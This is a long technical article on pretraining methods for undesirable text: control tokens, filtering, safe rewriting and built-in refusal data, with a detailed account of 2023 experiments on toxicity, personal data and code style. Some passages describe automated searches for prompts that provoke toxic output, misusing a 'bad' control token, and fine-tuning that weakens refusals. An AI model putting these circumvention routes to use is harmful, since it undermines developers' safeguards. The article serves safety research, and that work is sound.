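# Marking or rewriting undesirable text in language-model pretraining: control tokens, safe rewriting and built-in refusal data

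## Undesirable text in pretraining data and four ways to handle it

A large language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word), picking one, and repeating. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it copied from the public web, where there are insults, home addresses, broken code and instructions for hurting people. They usually delete some of this material before training and correct the model's behavior afterwards. Since 2023, several research groups have tried keeping the material in the training data but labeling it, rewriting it, or turning it into examples of someone declining a harmful request.

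### How a model picks up what it should not

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model guesses each next token in the training text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Nothing in this procedure separates good text from bad. For any given string, the best possible guess is a matter of counting, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) sets out:

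$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{string}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{string followed by next})}{\text{count}(\text{string})}$$

Suppose the words "only a complete" occur 1,000 times in the corpus and "idiot" follows 300 times. A model then meets the training objective perfectly if it gives "idiot" a probability of 30 percent. Most long strings occur once or never, so a real model has to generalize from similar ones, but the objective is the same.

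The same arithmetic applies to private details. If a person's name and the words "email me at" occur together only once in the corpus, a model that matches the corpus counts perfectly will predict the address that followed them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) points out that models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which becomes a privacy problem when the text identifies a living person. The paper also notes that a model given sloppy code in its prompt tends to continue with sloppy code, even if the user wanted something better, because sloppy lines follow sloppy lines in the corpus. The same happens with harmful instructions, since a page that begins like a recipe for a poison usually continues as one.

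A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. All training after pretraining is called post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes how the developers of the open model OLMo 2 post-trained it, first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

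One common form of post-training has a simple idealized description, which *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) gives: it reweights the pretrained model's probabilities by a reward. Written out for a possible answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$, and with a constant $\lambda$ that controls how far the model may move,

$$p_{\text{post}}(y) \propto p_{\text{pre}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

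Suppose the base model gives an insulting reply 2 percent of the time, the reward for it is 3 points lower than for a polite one, and $\lambda$ is 1. The insult's weight falls by a factor of about 20, and its probability ends near 0.1 percent. Under this formula, no finite reward could bring it to zero. Actual post-training only approximates the formula, but the worry that it makes undesirable text less likely without removing it recurs throughout the literature on this subject. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) puts it as "alignment is not unlearning".

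### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens, so any method that singles out undesirable text starts by scoring text automatically. Korbak and colleagues used a different scorer for each kind of undesirable text. For toxicity, they split documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments that returns the probability that a text is toxic. For personal data, they used Scrubadub, which matches patterns such as phone and credit card numbers and also recognizes names, and counted its detections per character. For Python code, they used pycodestyle, a rule checker, to count violations of Python's style guide in each line. A segment is the unit that receives one score, here a sentence or a line of code.

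A threshold turns the score into a label. Korbak and colleagues set it at zero for personal data, so a single detected phone number makes a sentence bad. For toxicity, the cutoff in their appendix is 0.00056, so even a sentence to which the classifier gives a 99.9 percent chance of being harmless is labeled bad.

Maini and colleagues wrote a rubric that grades harmful text from 0 to 5. Mild profanity gets a 1. Minor personal insults and casual medical advice with no disclaimer get a 2. Insults aimed at a social group get a 3, slurs and encouragement of self-harm get a 4, and hate speech, violent threats and the publication of someone's private details get a 5. Two models score each text: a language model given the rubric and a smaller classifier fine-tuned on scored examples. The higher score is used.

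Taking the higher score reduces false negatives (harmful text that the scorer lets through) but tends to increase false positives (harmless text that it flags). Recall is the share of truly harmful text that the scorer catches, and precision is the share of flagged text that is truly harmful. A stricter threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Maini and colleagues favored recall. They print some of the mistakes that candidate scorers made in their tests. One model gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Another gave a 3, for illegal activity, to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten.

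Such cases are common because harmful text is rare. Suppose 10,000 of a hypothetical million paragraphs are abusive, and a scorer catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 9,500 abusive paragraphs and 49,500 harmless ones, so about five in six flagged paragraphs are harmless. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), a study of deletion, a blocklist of terms removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, and a second classifier approved some of the documents the blocklist had caught.

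The effect of a false positive depends on what the developer does with the label. Deletion removes the sunglasses article, marking keeps it with the wrong label, and rewriting adds a pointless warning about radiation. A false negative has the same effect under all of these methods, since the harmful text goes into the training data as ordinary text.

### One forum post, four treatments

Consider an invented post from a car-repair forum:

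> Only a moron opens the coolant cap on a hot engine. The coolant is under pressure, so it sprays out boiling and scalds you. Let it cool first, genius.

It is mildly abusive, a 2 on the rubric above, and it contains something worth knowing.

**Deletion.** Filtering out whole documents removes the post and its explanation of why hot coolant is dangerous, along with every courteous reply on the same page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead, either letting the model see the flagged tokens without learning to predict them or replacing them with a blank placeholder. Rathi and Radford designed this to remove a subject (medicine) rather than a tone, but here it would remove "moron" and "genius" and keep the fact.

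**Marking.** The developer keeps the post word for word and adds control tokens, special tokens that mark a property of the text next to them. In conditional training, the method Korbak and colleagues favored, each segment gets its own token. The first sentence would get a token meaning "bad", the second a token meaning "good", and the third "bad" again, although half of that sentence is sound advice. When the finished model writes, the developer supplies the "good" token to request text of that kind. Maini and colleagues instead insert copies of one warning token, called a harmfulness tag, at a random 5 percent of positions in flagged text, or about two tags in a post of this length. The model learns to predict the tag, and a developer can treat a high probability for it as a warning.

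**Rewriting.** Another language model recasts the post so that the fact survives in safe surroundings, which is called recontextualization. The corpus might then hold something like this:

> A student asks why she should not open the coolant cap while the engine is hot. Her teacher explains that the coolant is under pressure and can spray out and burn her, so she should wait until the engine is cold. He adds that people online sometimes mock beginners for asking, and that this stops others from asking about real dangers.

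The rewritten text describes the insult instead of making it. But a rewriter may not keep all the facts, and early prompts that Maini and colleagues tried produced sanitized summaries that skipped details.

**Leaving it alone.** The developer keeps the post unchanged in the pretraining data, and the base model learns both the forum's rudeness and its mechanical knowledge. In post-training, the developer trains the model on polite answers to questions about coolant, or on pairs of a rude and a polite answer with the polite one marked as preferred.

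A more drastic rewrite could turn the post into a refusal dialogue, in which a user asks for a message that humiliates a beginner for asking about the coolant cap. The assistant declines without scolding, briefly explains why public mockery does harm, and offers to write a friendly warning instead, which can include the fact about pressure. Such dialogues are native refusal data when they are placed in the pretraining corpus. Maini and colleagues made them only from texts that scored 4 or 5, so their pipeline would have sent this post to the rewriter.

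Developers combine treatments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers deleted sexual and similar material from the pretraining corpus, removed sensitive personal data from it, and then did separate safety post-training. Deletion plus post-training is the usual baseline that marking and rewriting have to improve on.

### Bad behavior and dangerous knowledge

A developer who worries about the coolant post wants a model that doesn't insult people unless asked. The model should probably still know what an insult is, because it needs that knowledge to moderate comments or translate a novel. With a protocol for growing a pathogen, the developer may want the model not to have the knowledge at all, whoever asks and however they ask.

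Marking and rewriting shape what a model does by default. Korbak and colleagues say their methods let the model learn from undesirable text while steering it away from imitating that text when it writes. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, say rewriting is meant to keep the model's coverage of a topic, so that it "knows about" the thing without being inclined to do it. A determined user can change that default, however. For example, anyone who has the weights of a model trained on marked text can supply the "bad" token as easily as the "good" one.

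Developers can delete text from the pretraining data to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford tested this with medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, and the models trained on the filtered corpus scored around chance on medical licensing questions. Prompting can't recover knowledge a model never learned, but someone with the weights can still teach it by further training.

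The two aims conflict at one point, because a model has to recognize a harmful request to decline it, and a model that has never seen harmful text might not. Rathi and Radford argue that this objection holds for some kinds of text but not others. If a subject is missing from the pretraining data, its words are unfamiliar, so the model can easily spot requests about it and refusal training can teach the model to refuse them. Toxicity is harder to recognize, since abusive sentences consist largely of words the model has seen elsewhere. If Rathi and Radford are right, whether deletion helps or harms safety depends on which text the developer deletes.

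### How researchers measure the results

Four terms recur in the experiments, and each has a particular procedure behind it.

The misalignment score is the average score that a classifier or rule checker gives a model's outputs for an unwanted property, so lower is better. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model, mostly without any prompt, and scored them with the tool that had labeled the training data. The tool will therefore miss the same kinds of undesirable text in the outputs that it missed in the training data. Scores are comparable only within one property, because toxicity scores are probabilities and personal-data scores are detections per character.

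The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so lower is better. A second language model judges whether each reply complies, yes or no. Maini and colleagues did not count vague or very short replies as compliance, nor replies that discussed a harmful act, and they counted a request for malicious code only if the reply contained code. Base models do not normally answer requests, so for them the researchers rewrote each request as the opening of a text and checked whether the model completed it.

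Benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals even when nothing in the data concerns safety. Maini and colleagues, and later Sam and colleagues, used it as a stress test. They trained their finished models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then measured the attack success rate again. Many customers also fine-tune the models they download, so a low attack success rate is of limited use if it rises after this step.

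Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. To measure it, Maini and colleagues gave each model 300 harmless but alarming-sounding requests, and a judge sorted the replies into four groups: helpful, compliant but useless, partly refusing and fully refusing. The last two count as over-refusal. The judge's instructions include an example in which a model won't explain how to smash a piñata and suggests decorating it instead. Because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate, that rate needs to be read together with the over-refusal rate.

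Three of these measures concern behavior, and benign fine-tuning tests how durable that behavior is. To measure knowledge, researchers use exams, such as the medical questions above, and the amount of further training needed to restore a deleted subject.

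## Conditional training: predicting text given a quality label

Conditional training adds quality labels to the text a model trains on. In the version Korbak and colleagues published in February 2023, a program scores every segment of text and puts a control token in front of it, "good" if the score passes a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The model trains on this text with ordinary next-token prediction. When it generates text, the developer's software supplies the "good" token first.

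### The objective

Ordinary pretraining looks for the weights that make the training documents as probable as possible. Korbak and colleagues write this for a document $x$ with segments $x^1, x^2, \dots, x^{|x|}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j}\right)$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. There are $|x|$ segments, segment $i$ has $N_i$ tokens, and $x^i_j$ is the $j$-th token of that segment. The symbols to the right of the bar are the model's input, which consists of all earlier segments, $x^{<i}$, and the earlier tokens of the current segment, $x^i_{<j}$. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation. Each term is a logarithm, so a token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about −0.7 to the sum, and a token it gave 0.01 adds about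 −4.6. Training pushes the total up toward zero.

The conditional objective is the same logarithm, taken over a longer sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta\left(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|}\right), \qquad c^i = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \ge t \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The new symbols are the control token $c^i$, the threshold $t$ and the reward $R(x^i)$, which is the negative of the scorer's output, so a higher reward means better text. The model now predicts each token in segment $i$ from $c^i$ as well as the preceding text.

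The scorer computes $c^i$ from the whole segment, including words the model hasn't reached yet, so the control token carries information about what is coming. The previous section imagined a corpus in which "idiot" follows "only a complete" 300 times out of 1,000. Suppose 320 of those 1,000 sentences have the "bad" label, and 295 of the insults are among them. A model that matches the counts gives "idiot" a probability of 92 percent after the "bad" token and 0.7 percent after the "good" one. An ordinary model has no label and has to average over the two cases. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write out this average for a hidden property of the text, such as the website it came from. With the two labels as the property, and $s$ for the string "only a complete", it becomes

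$$p(\text{idiot} \mid s) = p(\text{good} \mid s)\, p(\text{idiot} \mid s, \text{good}) + p(\text{bad} \mid s)\, p(\text{idiot} \mid s, \text{bad})$$

The sum is 0.68 × 0.007 + 0.32 × 0.92, which is again 30 percent. The factors $p(\text{good} \mid s)$ and $p(\text{bad} \mid s)$ are the model's estimates of whether the text is good or bad, and whoever writes the preceding text controls them. Supplying the label removes these factors from the formula.

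Because control tokens are part of the sequence, the model learns to predict them too, and without intervention it would sometimes generate a "bad" token and continue with text to match. In their 2023 procedure, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both control tokens to zero when generating prose. For code they blocked only "bad", let the model generate "good" before each new line, and removed those tokens afterwards. They also left a random 1 percent of training sentences without a token, which brought the model's output slightly closer to that of GPT-3, their benchmark for general ability, with a negligible increase in misbehavior.

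### Four rival objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores.

Filtering drops a document from training if its average reward is too low:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \text{avg}(R(x)) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The average covers all segments of the document, so whether a bad segment is kept depends on the segments around it. Filtering can keep an insult on a long, courteous page and remove sound advice from an abusive thread. The researchers then made more than one pass over the remaining documents, so that this model trained on as many tokens as the others.

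Unlikelihood training imitates the good segments and lowers the probability of every token in the bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \le t}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\right)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second part. A token with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to that part, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. The penalty is therefore largest for the words the model predicts most confidently, and many of those are harmless even in an abusive sentence, such as "the" and "cap" in "Only a moron opens the coolant cap".

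Reward-weighted regression imitates every segment but gives less weight to those with a low reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})\, \exp\left(R(x^i)/\beta\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how steeply the weight falls as the reward drops. For toxicity, the reward runs from 0 (certainly harmless) to −1 (certainly toxic), and Korbak and colleagues used $\beta = 1$. A sentence scored −1 therefore keeps a weight of $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, so the model is still trained to imitate it at roughly a third of full strength. For personal data, the weight barely falls. A 100-character sentence containing one phone number has a reward of −0.01, which gives a weight of 0.999 if the formula and the published $\beta$ of 10 are taken at face value.

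Advantage-weighted regression uses the difference between the reward and a prediction of that reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\, \exp\left(A(x^i_j)/\beta\right) - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \left[V_\theta(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\right]^2$$

$V_\theta$ is an extra output of the same network that estimates, at each token, the reward of the segment. The advantage is $A(x^i_j) = R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)$. The second sum trains the estimate, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two sums. A bad segment keeps more of its weight when its low reward was predictable. Suppose a sentence has a reward of −0.9 and $\beta$ is 1. On a polite page, where the estimate is around −0.05, the sentence gets a weight of about 0.43. In a thread so abusive that the estimate is already −0.8, it gets 0.90,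 so the model learns to imitate it almost as strongly as it would in ordinary training.

Both regressions thus still train the model to imitate a lot of bad text, which may be part of the reason they did poorly in the 2023 experiments. Conditional training also teaches the model to imitate bad segments at full strength, but always after the "bad" token. This reliance on a token is a drawback in a product, because someone could omit it or use the wrong one. Models trained with the other four objectives need no token.

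### What happens when the labels are wrong

In his doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats alignment in general as Bayesian inference: one starts from a model that imitates internet text and conditions it on evidence about what people want. For a single segment and a quality label, this is Bayes' rule:

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

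With a fixed threshold, $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is 1 for segments that pass and 0 for the rest. An ideal model given the "good" token therefore produces only the passing segments, in their original proportions. An ideal model trained only on the passing segments would do the same.

That includes the scorer's mistakes. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 2 percent of segments are toxic, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the toxic ones while wrongly flagging 3 percent of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 segments:

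| | Labeled good | Labeled bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Clean | 95,060 | 2,940 | 98,000 |
| Total | 95,260 | 4,740 | 100,000 |

Of the 95,260 segments labeled good, 200 are toxic, or about 0.21 percent, down from 2 percent in the raw corpus. Deleting every flagged segment leaves the same 95,260, so the text treated as good is equally pure under both methods. Korbak and colleagues' own filter would leave a somewhat different set because it judges whole documents.

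Deletion and conditional training differ in how they treat the other 4,740 segments. Deletion removes them all from the training data, although 62 percent are clean. Conditional training keeps them, each preceded by the "bad" token, so the model can learn their vocabulary and facts, including those in the 1,800 toxic segments. This is useful if the subject is mechanics or history, but it is a reason to delete text whose subject makes it dangerous.

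A strict threshold also has a different drawback under conditional training than under deletion. Suppose the developer tightens the threshold until the classifier catches 98 percent of toxic segments but wrongly flags 15 percent of clean ones. The toxic share of the "good" text falls to about 0.05 percent, and the number of flagged segments rises to 16,660. Deleting them would remove a sixth of the corpus. Conditional training would keep all the text but label 14,700 clean segments with the "bad" token, making it a less reliable marker of toxic text. Rathi and Radford found in their deletion experiments that a stricter threshold can make up for a weak classifier, given enough pretraining compute.

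The example treats labeling errors as random, but real ones aren't. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that toxicity detectors rely heavily on swearwords and slurs, and that they overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", or that is in African American English. Labels from such a detector would put a disproportionate amount of this writing behind the "bad" token, and a model asked for "good" text would produce less of it. Deleting the flagged text instead would have the same bias and remove the writing altogether. A "good" token also means only that a segment passed one particular test. A toxicity classifier would give that token to a courteous sentence that recommends opening the coolant cap on a hot engine.

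### Earlier work

Researchers were conditioning text on explicit attributes by 2017, according to Castillo and colleagues' account of the field. The best-known large model of this kind is CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter system from the software company Salesforce. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, describe how they trained it on 140 gigabytes of text with a control code $c$ at the head of every sequence, so that it learned

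$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Most of the codes gave the text's origin, such as Wikipedia, books, product reviews or a particular Reddit forum. They took no extra work to make because the origin was already known. The customer's star rating, which preceded the text in the review data, came close to a quality label, although it judged the product rather than the writing. In examples from Keskar and colleagues, the model generated happy text about a hair product after "Rating: 5.0" and a complaint about a "complete waste of money" after "Rating: 1.0".

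Gehman and colleagues applied the idea to toxicity a year later, and it barely worked. They took GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained without such tokens, and continued its pretraining on about 150,000 documents, each preceded by a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token. They then gave the model sentence beginnings preceded by the "nontoxic" token and drew 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 88 to 84 percent for toxic beginnings and from 48 to 44 percent for harmless ones. Continuing the pretraining on nontoxic documents alone worked much better, lowering the chances to 59 and 23 percent, respectively.

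The 2023 form of conditional training differs from this in two ways that plausibly account for the gap. Korbak and colleagues labeled segments rather than documents, which they found to work substantially better. They also used labels from the start of pretraining, whereas Gehman and colleagues added them to a model that had already learned from unlabeled text. In the 2023 tests, fine-tuning with labels after ordinary pretraining did worse than labeling throughout.

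The other ancestor comes from reinforcement learning, which trains agents to collect rewards. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a language-model architecture on recordings of games and simulated robots. Each recording repeats the return-to-go (the sum of all rewards still to come), the state and the action taken, in that order. The researchers compute the return-to-go in hindsight and place it before what it describes, as with a quality label. To get good play, they start the sequence with a high return-to-go, let the model fill in the action, subtract whatever reward the action earns, and repeat. In a toy version, they trained a model only on random walks through a network of points. When they prompted it with the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths.

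In a test that closely parallels the choice between marking and deleting text, they also trained models without return labels on only the best 10 percent of the recordings. In the robot simulations, where recordings were plentiful, the two approaches scored about the same, averaging 56.1 with labels and 56.7 with selection. On four Atari games with only 1 percent of the available recordings, labeling everything did better, by a wide margin on two of them: 267.5 against 28.5 on Breakout and 106.1 against 2.5 on Pong. If this carries over to text, keeping flagged segments helps most when good text is scarce. That may be the case for a small language or a narrow technical subject, but not for general English web text.

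### Why the good token is no guarantee

Some of the risk comes from mislabeled text, as in the 0.21 percent above, but more comes from the preceding text. The model's output depends on every token in its context, and the control token is only one of them. In Gehman and colleagues' tests of ordinary GPT-2, beginnings that averaged about 12 tokens were enough to raise the chance of a toxic continuation from 48 to 88 percent.

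When the "good" token precedes a user's prompt such as "Only a moron", the model must continue a combination it rarely saw in training, because sentences that open this way nearly always had the "bad" token in front. The few exceptions were largely abusive sentences that the classifier had missed, so the training examples most similar to the prompt favor an insult. Korbak and colleagues put the "good" token before the adversary's words when they tested their models against hostile prompts. Misalignment scores were still rising after ten rounds of attack, although they stayed well below those of ordinary models on toxicity and personal data.

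The token's influence may also weaken as the generated text gets longer. In training, a "good" token came before each good sentence, except for the 1 percent of sentences left unlabeled. During generation, the procedure puts one "good" token at the start and blocks any more, and samples could run to 128 tokens. The model's only practice at writing a sentence without a token directly before it came from the unlabeled 1 percent.

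Castillo and colleagues also argue that how much a model learns to rely on its label depends on how much information the label adds to the preceding text, because the label reduces the lowest loss the model can reach by exactly that amount. If a thread has been abusive for ten sentences, a "bad" token before the eleventh adds little information, so training there gives the model little reason to attend to it. They see a general weakness in current models, which receive instructions and ordinary text through the same channel, and they built a model that reads its control signals through a separate one.

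Finally, a user can supply the "bad" token on purpose, and this works better the more successful the training was. When Chen and colleagues varied the return they asked for over a wide range, the return the model achieved followed it closely, down as well as up. A company that runs the model on its own servers can strip control tokens from what users type. People who have the weights don't need to insert the token, because they can stop blocking the model from generating it. A model that matches the illustrative corpus above would then begin about one segment in twenty with "bad", and more than that after an abusive prompt.

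## The 2023 experiments on toxicity, personal data and code style

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and the four other objectives on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal data, and writing Python code that follows PEP8, the official style guide. Much of the later work on marking text builds on their results, although the models were very small even for 2023.

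### Models, data and measures

Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers trained a separate model from scratch for each combination of task and objective. Each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount that scaling research at the time recommended for a model of that size. For toxicity and personal data, they used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and papers. For code, they used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

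They needed a measure of general ability to set against the misalignment score. They drew 4,096 texts of at most 64 tokens from GPT-3, a far larger model with 175 billion parameters, and compared the probability GPT-3 gave each text with the probability their own model $\pi_\theta$ gave it:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT3}}, \pi_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT3}}(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}$$

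This is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 if the two models assign the same probability to every text, and it grows as the small model assigns lower probability to GPT-3's text. For code, the reference was a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method has both a lower misalignment score and a lower divergence.

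The researchers used three benchmarks in addition to the divergence. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. GLUE is a set of text classification tasks, such as judging sentiment. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on eight of these tasks before testing it. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs, which are run against test cases.

### Toxicity

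Samples from the ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much, for the conditionally trained model. Because an average can hide a few very toxic samples, Korbak and colleagues also measured the expected highest score among 25 samples. Conditional training reduced this by a similar factor, more than any other objective did.

The control token still worked imperfectly. The average output scored about twice the 0.00056 cutoff for "good" sentences in training. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers scored each output whole and the training text sentence by sentence.)

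Of the five objectives that used scores, conditional training had the lowest toxicity and the lowest divergence from GPT-3. Filtering had the second-lowest toxicity, and unlikelihood training also reduced toxicity a great deal. The two regression objectives were barely less toxic than ordinary pretraining and lost a good deal of general ability. With conditional training and filtering, toxicity was still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered it further.

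On LAMBADA, the conditionally trained model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, and the other four were worse. These are the average GLUE scores, where higher is better:

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
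| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size scored 76.0, and a network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression on toxicity did not do much better than no pretraining. The training setup may be partly responsible. Korbak and colleagues tuned the batch size (the number of texts the model sees between weight updates) for each run, and used 1,024 for the two regressions on toxicity and 64 for the other objectives. If the texts were equally long, those two models received a sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. On personal data, where every objective used a batch size of 64, both regressions did about as well on GLUE as the rest.

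Unlikelihood training caused a more specific loss of ability, in classifying sentences as positive or negative. On the GLUE task that tests this, its toxicity model scored 81.9, compared with 89.0 for the ordinary model, 88.5 for the conditionally trained one and 79.9 for the network without pretraining. Lowering the probability of words in hostile sentences may have damaged the model's knowledge of hostile and negative language in general, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

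### Personal data

The conditionally trained model ended at 0.0013 detections per character. At roughly four characters per token, that is about two detections for every three samples of the maximum length, 128 tokens. Scrubadub's detections include any mention of a person, place or organization, so a sentence about the weather in Paris counts the same as somebody's phone number. The score therefore largely measures how often a model uses proper names, and is a weaker measure of leaked private details.

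This may also explain why filtering did so badly on general ability. Filtering came second to conditional training on the misalignment score, but it diverged from GPT-3 more than any other method. The published threshold works out to about one detection per 3,500 characters. News stories and encyclopedia articles name people and places much more often than that, so a filter this strict would remove most of them. Conditional training kept the same sentences and put the "bad" token in front of them.

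The damage hardly shows on GLUE, where all the objectives except reward-weighted regression scored within about a point of ordinary pretraining (right-hand column of the table). Repeated fine-tuning runs of the same model often differed by that much. On LAMBADA, the conditionally trained model again scored slightly higher than the ordinary one, and unlikelihood training matched it.

### Code style

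On PEP8, filtering had a lower misalignment score than conditional training, the only time any rival did. Conditional training stayed on the frontier because the filtered model again paid the largest penalty in divergence, this time from Codex. That made conditional training the only objective on the frontier in all three tasks. (A figure caption by Korbak and colleagues calls it strictly optimal on code style, which cannot be right if filtering scored better.)

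The ranking of the objectives changed on HumanEval, which measures whether a program works. Ordinary pretraining did better than every objective that used scores, except that filtering matched it on the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. Conditional training did no better than filtering or either regression, and unlikelihood training came last.

The filtered model had the highest measured divergence from Codex, but it was the best of the five at writing working programs. At least on code, divergence from a bigger model was a poor guide to usefulness.

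The HumanEval setup may also have put conditional training at a disadvantage. In the code-style test, the model could generate a "good" token before each new line, but on HumanEval the researchers put one at the start and blocked the model from generating more. The model then had to write whole functions without a token before each line, although 99 percent of its training lines had one. Korbak and colleagues did not report HumanEval results with the tokens allowed.

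### Searching for prompts that provoke bad output

Most of these scores come from samples that the models generated without a prompt. Korbak and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that provoke misaligned responses. They started with a pool of prompts written by people and scored each one by the average misalignment of 512 responses from the model under attack. They then drew four prompts, favoring those with high scores. For toxicity, a prompt scoring 0.5 was about 150 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0. They gave the four prompts as examples to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and added the 20 new prompts it wrote to the pool. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole search ten times per model.

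Conditional training and filtering held up best overall. On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained model's average score after ten rounds was as little as a tenth of the ordinary model's. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity but the least robust on personal data, where it did no better than ordinary pretraining. This is plausibly because swearwords are a small group of tokens that a model can learn to avoid everywhere, whereas phone numbers consist of digits it needs elsewhere. Unlikelihood training's toxicity result also held on a fixed set of provocative prompts from Gehman and colleagues.

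No method reached a plateau within the ten rounds, so a longer search would probably have found worse prompts.

Conditional training compares less favorably on the single worst prompts than on the averages. On toxicity, responses to the most effective prompt averaged 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the conditionally trained one and 0.008 for the one trained with unlikelihood. The 0.16 is about 150 times the conditionally trained model's score without a prompt. On personal data, the worst prompt for the conditionally trained model scored 0.058, higher than the 0.036 for the ordinary model's worst prompt. The conditionally trained model's worst prompt was a string of invented email addresses, which a language model naturally continues with more email addresses.

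On code, the worst prompts scored 0.71 for conditional training and 0.41 for ordinary pretraining, but these figures mean little because the researchers scored the prompt together with the response for this task. An attacker could therefore raise the score by writing badly formatted code in the prompt.

### Less varied output

Training a model to avoid some kinds of text can make its output monotonous. For toxicity and personal data, Korbak and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of single tokens over 2,048 samples, which is high when a model spreads its output over many different words. They measured degeneration as the share of distinct tokens within a sample, which falls when a model repeats itself.

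Conditional training reduced diversity, and filtering did so to a lesser degree, but neither made individual samples much more repetitive. The other three objectives kept the ordinary model's diversity but made samples slightly more repetitive. None of the models collapsed into a few stock phrases. Some loss of diversity is expected, because a model that avoids proper names or anything faintly rude has fewer words to use, but the measurements do not distinguish this from a loss of harmless variety.

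### Limits of the design

The same classifier labeled the training text and scored the output, so the thirteenfold drop shows only that the model learned the classifier's distinction between good and bad text. Korbak and colleagues did not have people rate the samples, so the experiment does not show how well that distinction matches what people find offensive.

A classifier's labels can be a poor match for the property they are meant to measure. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports error rates for a different safety classifier, used to grade documents from an open model's pretraining mix. Of 975 documents it predicted to be severely harmful, re-annotation confirmed 2.7 percent as severe and found 61 percent benign. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets, source code and domain registration records. A model trained on such labels and evaluated with the same classifier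 would score better for avoiding safety data sheets. The problem is smaller for code style because pycodestyle checks most of the PEP8 rules that define the task, although a program can follow PEP8 and still be wrong.

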